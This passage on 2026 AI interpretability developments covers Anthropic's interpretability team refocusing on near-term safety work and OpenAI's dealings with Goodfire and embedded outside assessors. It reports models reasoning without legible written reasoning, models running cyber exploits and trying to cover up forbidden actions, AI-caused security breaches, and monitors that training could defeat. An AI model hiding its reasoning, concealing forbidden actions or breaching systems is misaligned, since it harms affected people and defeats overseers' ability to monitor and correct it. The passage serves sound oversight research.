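A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

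One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need to inspect activations to catch problems they can now catch by reading. This is the strongest argument for the change, because researchers are very unlikely to have a complete account of how such models work in time.

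The second reason is that models have already caused trouble. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced it. Interpretability researchers are well placed to help. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's future behaviour.

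Anthropic's team still plans to do basic science on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly through small components. The commenter's warning about optimisation also applies to monitors that read activations, which could lose their value if developers trained models to satisfy them.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

Interest in how models work internally continues. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial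 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's rules for the scheme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which matter because OpenAI has considered buying one of the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
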